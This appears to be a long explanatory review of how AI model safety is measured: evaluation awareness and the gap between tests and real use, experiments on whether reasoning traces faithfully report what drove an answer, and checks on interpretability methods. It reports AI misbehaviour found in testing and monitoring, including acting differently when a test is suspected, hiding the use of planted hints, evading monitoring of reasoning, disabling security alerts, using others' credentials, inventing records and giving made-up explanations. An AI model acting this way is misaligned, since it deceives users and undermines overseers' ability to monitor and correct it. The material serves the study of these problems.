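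If a model recognises 99% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, only 30 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. Those 30 support an upper bound of about 10% on its rate of misbehaviour in that situation. Running more of the same tests would lower the bound only slowly.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

In December 2026, OpenAI described how well its measurements carry over from tests to production, meaning real use. OpenAI researchers use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised. Contrary to what the Sonnet 4.5 case would suggest, OpenAI found that models that do a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

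OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that it happens partly because of what a model thinks a test measures. For instance, a model that took a scenario to be a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would have obeyed in real use. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so testers cannot correct for it just by assuming that the true failure rate is higher.

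Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production. A test like OpenAI's may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models, but not for calculating a 3/n bound, which requires the actual failure rate. OpenAI gives no figures for the gap between test and production. Its finding is about one kind of behaviour, so other tests may not exaggerate misbehaviour in the same way.

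### Better samples and monitoring

A reliabilist can accept most of these criticisms and conclude that people need better records. Williams and colleagues tried to produce a better record before a model's release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real use.

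The method correctly predicted whether the rate of some prohibited content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they have caused trouble before, got seven right. The method was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2.

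Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

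Monitoring models in use addresses some of the remaining problems, because each new version builds up its own record. Through such monitoring, OpenAI discovered that an agent told not to send Slack messages had also disabled security alerts. The company also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour by changing a model's tasks and surroundings. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because the agents create conditions meant to provoke it.

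Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has begun. This may be acceptable for an offensive reply, which a company can apologise for, but not for an attack that nobody can undo. Monitors can miss failures too, so a model's record could look clean because nobody had spotted them. Williams and colleagues say that detecting deception often depends on a model revealing its intentions in its reasoning trace. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

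For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest testing more heavily where failure is likely and then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose a failure can happen only in the 0.1% of conversations in which an agent has access to passwords. To support an overall failure rate below one in 10 million, testers would need 30,000 trials of those conversations without a failure, instead of 30 million trials of all kinds. But they would have to know that the failure cannot happen in other conversations, and they could not learn that from the trials with passwords. Williams and colleagues add that even this method would miss dangers from a model's new abilities if old conversations give it no occasion to use them.

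The same difficulty arises whenever people rely on a track record in a new case. Every new use differs from the old ones in some way, and a count of past successes does not show which differences matter. Doctors are unsure how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys clear it from the body and that ibuprofen slows this down, so they warn patients on lithium about ibuprofen. They could have learned to give that warning from case reports alone, but only after some patients had fallen ill.

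## Whether reasoning traces report what produced the answer

A track record does not show which differences between cases affect a model's output. The model's reasoning trace might, if the trace were faithful. In 2020, the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg described a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output. They warned researchers not to confuse faithfulness with plausibility, and noted that people had used "faithful" in several ways.

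Researchers can't check a large model's trace against the definition directly, because they have no separate record of the model's reasoning to compare it with. Instead, they test narrower claims. One is that the answer depends on the trace, so that changing the text would change the answer. Another is that the trace mentions whatever influenced the answer. A third is that the trace contains no steps that read like reasoning but make no difference to the answer.

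A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a bank's model calculates in its trace that an applicant's debts are 52% of her income, and then refuses her a loan. An engineer changes 52% to 22% and lets the model continue, and it approves the loan. The decision depends on the trace, but the trace is incomplete if her postcode also affected the decision and the trace left it out. Or suppose a model writes that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and then answers "Austin". This trace may well mention everything that mattered, but the answer did not depend on the written steps if the model would have given it without them.

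### Changing the steps

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether answers depend on reasoning traces by altering them. After a model wrote out its reasoning for a question, they either cut the trace short and asked for the answer immediately, or put a mistake into one of the steps and let the model continue. If the answer stayed the same, the missing or corrupted steps had probably not determined it. They also reworded traces to check whether the model was using information in the exact phrasing that a reader would miss. Models varied widely in how much they relied on their traces, and larger ones often relied on them less.

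In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a similar test on questions of different difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In a maths problem they might change a 2 to a 7, and in a biology question they might insert a confident statement that a wrong option was right. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

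| Questions | Correct without interference | Followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Planted errors carried through to the answer more often when the questions were harder for the model. But Jia and Mu had altered numbers and operations in the maths problems and statements in the other questions, so the kind of error could have explained the difference. They therefore also swapped the kinds of error. Misleading statements in school maths problems led the model astray only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of error.

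The test can make a trace look less important than it is, because a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and recovers has checked its own trace rather than ignored it. Jia and Mu tried to separate checking from ignoring, but their AI judge was unreliable on this point. Depending on its instructions, it classed from 4% to 89% of the answers that survived as cases of ignoring the error. It was much better at recognising when a model had followed an error. Two people who independently read 500 of the continuations agreed about that every time.

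The test could also mislead in the other direction, because a model that finds a puzzle hard will probably find it hard to spot a mistake in the working too. Some of the 40.9% may therefore reflect poor checking. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so they cannot fully separate hard questions from weak models. A small model trained specifically to reason followed planted errors less often. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages may be quite different for a large commercial model. But the pattern is what one would expect if models need to write things down only for long calculations.

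Another problem is that after a step is deleted from the text, the model's weights may still contain the same information. Tutek and colleagues addressed this by changing a model's weights to remove the information in a particular step. According to Šekrst, they found that the answer relied on some steps but not on others.

### Planting a hint

The second main test is whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer. When Turpin and colleagues made models favour answers in a particular position, the traces did not mention position. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post otherwise sceptical of claims that traces are unfaithful, accepts that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which a question affects the answer only through the trace.

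In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces report what produced the answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. Then they asked again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

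Suppose researchers do this with 1,000 questions, the hint changes 200 answers, and 50 of those 200 traces mention it. The rate is

50/200 = 25%

The other 800 questions do not count, because nobody has shown that the hint affected those answers.

Some of the 200 changes may have nothing to do with the hint, since models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second attempt. To correct for this, researchers can look at how often the model switched to options that nobody had hinted at. With four options, there are two of these: neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If the model switched to one of them on 20 questions, that makes about 10 switches per option, so about 10 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. The corrected rate is then

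50/(200 − 10) ≈ 26%

The correction hardly matters here, but it would matter more for a model that changed its answers erratically. If the model had switched to each of the other two options 100 times, the corrected rate would be 50%.

Chen and colleagues applied a correction of this kind and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a higher score. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these models learned to use the hint but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

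These rates are low, but older models did worse. James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that models trained to reason mention such cues much more often than models without that training. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Austin Meek and colleagues scored models on monitorability, which combines faithfulness with how much a trace spells out. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, while a non-reasoning model from the same company scored 43.9%.

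Young repeated the hint test on a much larger scale, with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The models could answer most of the questions correctly without a hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers in ways he could score. By his main measure, the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not mention hints noticeably more often than smaller ones.

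DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests this is partly because his hints were more explicit. In one hint, for example, he told the model in plain English that the grading system expects a certain letter, whereas Chen and colleagues had used computer code. A model is presumably more likely to mention something the prompt spells out. If so, neither figure is much of a guide to how often a model would mention a postcode that nobody had pointed out.

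The kind of hint also mattered. Models mentioned a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time. Young wonders whether training has taught models to flag misconduct, which would explain why they mention leaked answers more often. He also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Readers of traces therefore have more reason to worry about missing influences that look harmless than ones that look improper.

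These tests are getting harder to run on the best models, because hints change their answers less often. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted hints much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the test less informative. If a hint changes only four answers in 1,000, the measured faithfulness rate is based on four traces. The LessWrong forum post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's remark but disagrees that such tests have stopped working.

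Meek and colleagues propose also using the traces in which the model kept its answer despite a misleading cue, which made up 67–76% of their cases. Many of these traces did not mention the cue either, which Meek and colleagues count as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too harsh, since a doctor who ignores an irrelevant remark has no need to write it down. But it would be useful to know that a model had noticed the cue and rejected it, particularly if the same cue might sway it next time.

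### Who decides what counts as a mention

The share of traces counted as acknowledging the hint depends on the classifier. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed any trace without a match to a panel of three AI judges. The third used a single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, respectively.

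The gap was widest when the hint was the professor's opinion. The phrase search with its panel counted 97.3% of those traces as faithful, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. The phrase search and panel accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that they rejected. A typical disputed trace might mention that the professor favours C and then contain an argument for C, with no acknowledgement of relying on the hint.

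The stricter question used with Sonnet seems closer to what people want to know. The hint changed the answer in most of these cases, so an apparently independent argument for C is misleading even if the trace mentions the professor. However, Young did not check any of the classifiers against human readers, and Sonnet could also be making mistakes.

The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one classifier, with 98.9%, and seventh under another, with 68.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in Young's main study that relative rankings remained stable across the classifiers. A buyer who chose a model for its faithfulness score could easily end up with a different model depending on how the classifier defined faithfulness.

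### What reaches the final answer

People who use a model often read only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint, and searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. They almost never appeared only in the answer.

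This is good evidence that traces reveal more than answers do, but it is less alarming than it sounds. In most of the cases from the models with the largest gaps, the answer was a bare letter such as "C", and the instructions had asked the model to select exactly one option. Omitting the reasons from such an answer is hardly deceptive. The word search is also crude, because it looked for words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a trace for reasons unrelated to the hint. Some of the traces that seem to acknowledge a hint may therefore not do so.

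A few answers were misleading as well as incomplete. One question about catheters and diabetes came with a hint pointing to option D. DeepSeek-R1's trace included the fact that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. Its answer was D, with the explanation that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, an argument that appears nowhere in the trace. Someone who read only the answer would have seen a plausible medical reason that had nothing to do with the model's choice.

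### Clues that take some working out

In most of these experiments, the model could use the hint without any written reasoning, for example by copying the letter C. METR tested hints that were harder to use, on questions that the models could not realistically answer without them. Such a hint might be that the answer is A if the digits of 4,729 × 386 add up to an even number. To use it, a model has to work out that the product is 1,825,394 and that its digits add up to 32.

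According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always tell from its trace that it was using one. The same model might copy a professor's answer without mentioning it, but write out the multiplication when a clue required it.

This result largely reconciles the defenders of traces with their critics. The low rates in the hint tests come from influences a model can absorb in a single pass, whereas many of the harms people fear from AI agents would take planning. But METR's finding covers only cases where the model needed to write, and a stronger model may be able to do the multiplication without writing it down. The finding also concerns whether a monitor can detect that a model is using a clue, which is possible even when the trace is too partial or confusing to explain how the model reached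 its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava think a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. They object to hint tests even when the questions are easy, arguing that the tests rely on the assumption that a model's computation can be neatly described as a series of steps.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

The remaining claim is that every part of a trace helps produce the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using three methods to predict a model's final answer partway through its trace. The first used a probe to read the model's activations for the text so far. The second interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. The third showed the text so far to another AI model, which judged whether the trace had yet indicated an answer. If the first two methods can identify the answer long before a reader of the text can, the model has settled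 on it without indicating this in the trace.

They tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. On exam questions that mostly require recalling facts, the probe could often read the answer from the activations almost from the start, while the trace still read as if the answer were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the trace grew.

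Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy, with a gap of zero meaning that they improved at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the factual questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the difference between the two sets was smaller, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227, so its text partly lagged behind the probe even on the hard science questions.

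Calling some of these traces "theatre" may be unfair. A student who sees at once that the answer is B may still sensibly check the other options. Her checking is pointless only if it could not have changed her mind, and finding that she kept her answer does not show that it couldn't have. However, the researchers also stopped the models as soon as the probe could predict the answer with confidence. This cut the text by up to 80% on the factual questions and up to 30% on the science questions with similar accuracy, so if the extra steps were checks, they rarely caught errors.

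Some signs of hesitation did seem genuine. Backtracking and expressions of sudden realisation appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. But the results were inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same moment, so a reader cannot assume that a model changed its answer where it wrote "wait".

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in several model families. A trace typically moves through a few temporary guesses, then reaches a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. The remaining steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping traces once the answer was stable shortened them by up to 55% with hardly any loss of accuracy. The last third of a long trace may therefore be the least useful part for explaining an answer, even though it often reads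 like a careful conclusion.

Decisions about what to do can also form early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence from the model's activations before the model had finished reasoning, and in some cases before it had written anything. When the researchers steered the activations along the direction the probe had found, the decision reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test.

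When steering reversed a decision, the trace often gave reasons for the new one, even though the decision had changed only because someone had altered the model's activations. This is strong evidence that a trace can rationalise, though only in an artificial situation. For some models and tests, most decisions survived the steering, with as few as 7% reversed, perhaps because the direction was not their main cause or because the written reasoning outweighed it.

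### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In all these experiments, researchers inferred what had happened inside the model from its behaviour or from a probe. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used attribution graphs, which allowed a more direct comparison. In one example, researchers prompted the model to add 36 and 59.

The graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave about 92. The other used only the last digits. Because 6 + 9 = 15, the total must end in 5. Together these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

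When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, as children learn to do at school. Nothing in the graph corresponded to this method. The explanation is plausible and mathematically correct, but it does not describe what the model did. Both methods give 95, so nobody could have discovered this from the answer alone.

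The model probably learned the two skills separately. Training on text full of sums taught it to get totals right, and training on people's explanations taught it how people describe addition, but nothing required its description to match its method.

The model in this case answered first and explained afterwards, like the shoppers who had already chosen their stockings. The case is therefore not quite about a reasoning trace, though it is often cited against them. The sum was also easy enough to do in one pass, so there were no written steps on which the answer could depend. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it might have used that line to reach the answer.

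In a more damaging example from the same study, the researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number, multiplied by 5 and rounded down, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model could not calculate such a cosine unaided. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The graph showed that it had arrived at 0.8 by working backwards from the 4. Šekrst describes findings like this as confabulation that is visible in the graph but not in the text.

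That trace could pass a test of whether the answer depends on it, since changing 0.8 to 0.5 might well change the result. It also contains no obviously unused step. But it misleads the reader by presenting 0.8 as a reason for 4, when the model chose 0.8 in order to reach 4. Removing the user's suggestion and asking the question again would probably reveal this, but cutting and corrupting steps would not.

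### Training models to write more informative traces

Developers may be able to make reasoning traces more faithful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) give a model a question containing a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and collect its trace and answer. A second model, the simulator, reads both and predicts how the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is right, they count the trace as faithful and reward it.

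When a trace misleads the simulator, the first model rewrites it to state that the cue influenced the answer. Hase and Potts then train the model towards the traces that worked and away from those that did not. They want the trace to show when the model has followed the professor, but they don't try to stop it from doing so.

A model could cheat on a simpler version of this by always claiming that the cue had influenced it. So the researchers combined two numbers into one score:

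score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that flagged every answer would catch all the influenced ones but wrongly flag all the others, so it would score zero. Training raised GPT-OSS 120B's score by about 35 points when the questions contained cues. Describing the test to the model or letting it reason for longer helped much less.

The improvement did not extend far beyond cues of this sort. Hase and Potts also had an AI model write more varied what-if questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance, and training improved the simulator's accuracy on these by only about 2 points. A model that had learned to report the influence of cues for an option, such as "the professor thinks it's A", also did not learn to report the influence of cues against one, such as "the professor thinks it isn't A".

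This suggests that the model learned to recognise and disclose a certain kind of influence, rather than to be candid in general as readers of traces would like. That is still useful if developers know what to train for. The method also rewards models for what they write in their traces, which OpenAI tries to avoid because it might teach a model to write what its readers want to see. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by rewarding accurate predictions rather than reasoning that sounds good, but nobody has shown that the benefits last through the rest of a commercial model's training.

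Developers may need a remedy like this, because OpenAI and Anthropic both report signs that their newest models do more reasoning without writing it down or have become harder to monitor through their traces.

### Which questions a trace can answer

A trace is most useful for studying reasoning that the model had to write down in order to use. If an agent planned an attack in several stages or did a long calculation, its trace can probably show the plan or where the calculation went wrong. A reader can confirm this by changing a step and letting the model continue. Traces are also useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, as when METR's investigators found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were worried about a scorer.

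Reasoning traces are much worse at ruling causes out than at revealing them. Suppose that a postcode affects 200 of a bank's 1,000 loan refusals, and that the model's trace mentions it in 70% of those cases and in no others. Then 140 traces mention the postcode and 860 don't, but it still affected 60 of those 860 refusals, or about 7%. If the traces mention it in only 25% of the cases it affects, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did with hints, it affected 150 of the 950 refusals whose traces omit it, or about 16%. In that case, an auditor who began with a 20% suspicion and found no mention of the postcode would lower her estimate only to 16%. She would learn more by changing the postcode and running the application again.

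A trace is also poor evidence of how a model did a task it can complete in one step. It may describe a method the model never used, as with 36 + 59, and it cannot reliably show when the model reached its answer. An applicant who reads three paragraphs weighing her income against her debts can't tell whether the model had already settled on refusing her before it wrote them.

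## Whether an explanation that passes its tests is the right one

Unlike a reasoning trace, which is only text, activations are part of a model's computation. But researchers still have to work out what the activations mean, so examining them may not settle what a trace leaves open. Sceptics argue that wrong explanations can pass the usual tests, and that an explanation that passes may be only one of many that fit.

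*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a 2009 experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a scanner measures 10,000 spots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 10 will seem active even if none are.

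A routine statistical correction removes the effect, but the study's only figure shows the uncorrected results. According to *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on brain images, many readers misunderstood the study because of this. The salmon study was an argument for doing the statistics properly, and neuroscientists continued to use scanners.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI researchers' methods have found explanations even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It calls these explanations dead salmons. An early case involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced classifiers' weights with random numbers and found that some of the maps still looked plausible.

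### What each test rules out

Suppose an engineer thinks a bank's lending model keeps track of whether an applicant is self-employed. She trains a probe that can read this from the model's activations. This shows that the information is present, but the model might never use it.

She ablates the direction that the probe found, and the model's decisions about self-employed people change. This shows that the direction affects those decisions, but she still doesn't know what information it carries. A car stops if someone removes the battery, but that doesn't show that the battery turns the wheels. Removing part of a network can also damage it in some general way.

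She can test what the direction carries with activation patching, which means taking its value from a self-employed person's application and inserting it while the model processes an employee's. If the model then treats the employee exactly as it would treat a self-employed person with the same finances, general damage to the model's processing is a poor explanation, because damage would rarely produce that specific mistake. Anthropic got this kind of result when it replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of Texas with that of California.

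Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a pattern of activations represents something only if it meets three criteria adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: information, use and misrepresentation. The misrepresentation criterion requires that researchers can make the model mistake an input for something else, on the principle that something can represent the world only if it could also misrepresent it.

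A pattern that meets all three criteria is still only part of an explanation. The engineer knows that the model keeps track of self-employment, but not how it combines this with debts and income to reach a decision.

### Testing a whole algorithm

To test a complete explanation, researchers need to compare the proposed algorithm, step by step, with what the network does. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a way to do this using causal abstraction, an idea from the study of causal models. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations.

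The usual score is called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers choose two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the base but give one of its variables the value it would have had on the source, and note the output. Then they run the network on the base and replace the activations that are supposed to hold that variable with those from the source. They repeat this for many pairs:

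accuracy = swaps where the network gives the algorithm's output ÷ swaps tried

Exclusive-or shows why this is stricter than a test of behaviour. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it first works out whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then answers 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another checks for *a* without *b* and for *b* without *a*, and answers 1 if it finds either. Both algorithms give the right answer for all four possible inputs, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one a network uses.

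The network in this example has two hidden units, the neurons between its input and output. One computes OR and the other computes AND, and the network outputs 1 if the OR unit's value is larger than the AND unit's. The table shows these values alongside the ones the second algorithm needs.

| a, b | OR unit | AND unit | "a without b" | "b without a" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
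| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activations. In the second algorithm, "a without b" is 1 for one of these inputs and 0 for the other, so no mapping from the hidden activations can recover it.

The second algorithm fails to predict the result of a swap. Let the base input be 1, 0 and the source input be 0, 1. Replacing the base's value for "a without b" with the source's changes it from 1 to 0, while "b without a" stays at 0, so the output should be 0. But the network has the same hidden state for both inputs, so swapping any part of it changes nothing, and the output is still 1.

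With four inputs there are 16 pairs of base and source. The first algorithm gets every swap right for both of its variables. For the second algorithm's variable "a without b", at least five of the 16 swaps must fail under any mapping, so that algorithm can score at most 11/16, or about 69%. The intervention therefore rules out the second algorithm, which testing only inputs and outputs could not do.

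### Running the method on an untrained network

Researchers can also check a result by applying the same method to a network that cannot contain what they are looking for. If the method still finds something, the original result may be weak evidence of what the model learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test of probes on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The researchers trained the probes to read from BERT's activations whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. Then they reset BERT's weights at random 100 times and trained new probes on each random network. The probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than those on the random networks at any layer.

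A random network has learned nothing about films, but it turns the word "dreadful" into much the same numbers each time the word occurs. A probe can learn from its own training examples that those numbers go with bad reviews. The probes' success was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment, though it may have.

Some findings hold up under the control. Other researchers had reported that language models develop a sense of geography, because a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. In Pythia-160M, a small model often used in research, a probe could already account for about 45% of the variation in location from the vectors that enter the first layer. Passing those vectors through layers with random weights lowered this to 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly so by the last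 layer. So the model does develop some sense of geography, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The statistics are simple. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the real one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 random networks are enough to reach 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers have little excuse for leaving this test out, since they can make a random network from any model whose weights they have, while a neuroscientist cannot reset a person's brain to run the same check.

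Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To judge whether a feature was interpretable, they had another AI model write an explanation of it from examples, then use that explanation to judge which marked words in other examples really activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

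Explanations could fail the method's test. When Heap and colleagues fed in fresh random numbers every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent vector, the explanations did little better than chance. A network with random weights keeps enough of its input for an autoencoder to find features such as "this is the word 'cat'", and an explanation of that feature is easy to write and correct.

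Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random copies, they still responded to only one or a few. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained models that the standard score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture what a model has learned, but they object to treating a high score as proof. The same check would be worth running on Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B.

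### One small network, thousands of explanations

Controls rule out explanations that would fit anything. A harder problem is that several explanations may fit a trained network and fail, as they should, on a random one. Statisticians say that evidence identifies an answer if it leaves only one possibility. For example, knowing that two numbers add up to 10 doesn't identify them, but if you also know that they differ by 2, they must be 4 and 6.

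In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to compute exclusive-or. The researchers searched all its subnetworks and found 85 circuits that could compute exclusive-or perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logical steps, which makes roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

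They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for places in the network where each might be. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways. The test therefore excluded neither algorithm, although it had excluded one of two for the same task in the network with one OR unit and one AND unit.

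The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid way to map an algorithm onto them.

These numbers overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count a working circuit with one harmless extra connection as a new circuit. Also, a circuit that can do the task on its own may not be the one that does it in the full network. But these points don't explain why two different algorithms both passed.

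It is unclear how far the finding applies to language models. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn many more tasks, so they might have fewer explanations too. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large models has to show why, which seems fair.

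### When the mapping does the work

In a large model, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a mapping to locate it. The mapping transforms a layer's activations into new coordinates. Researchers then swap some of those coordinates between two inputs and transform the result back. They usually allow only linear mappings, in practice rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

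*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be as complicated as anyone likes, then, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The most important assumption is that no two inputs leave a layer in the same state. A complicated enough mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't, by recovering the input from the activations, calculating what the algorithm would have calculated, and putting the layer into a state that leads to the required output.

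This result does not apply to the network with the OR and AND units, because those units take the same values for the inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1. An intervention could rule out the rival algorithm only because the network had discarded information that the algorithm needed. Language models seem to discard much less. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps every input distinct, and they cite evidence that trained networks nearly do so too.

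They also trained such mappings on real models. In one task, the model reads a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. With a complicated mapping, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task at all. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that these models contained the algorithm.

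When Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on names that had not appeared in its training, its accuracy was low. It had learned facts about particular names, which counts against a claim to have found a general algorithm.

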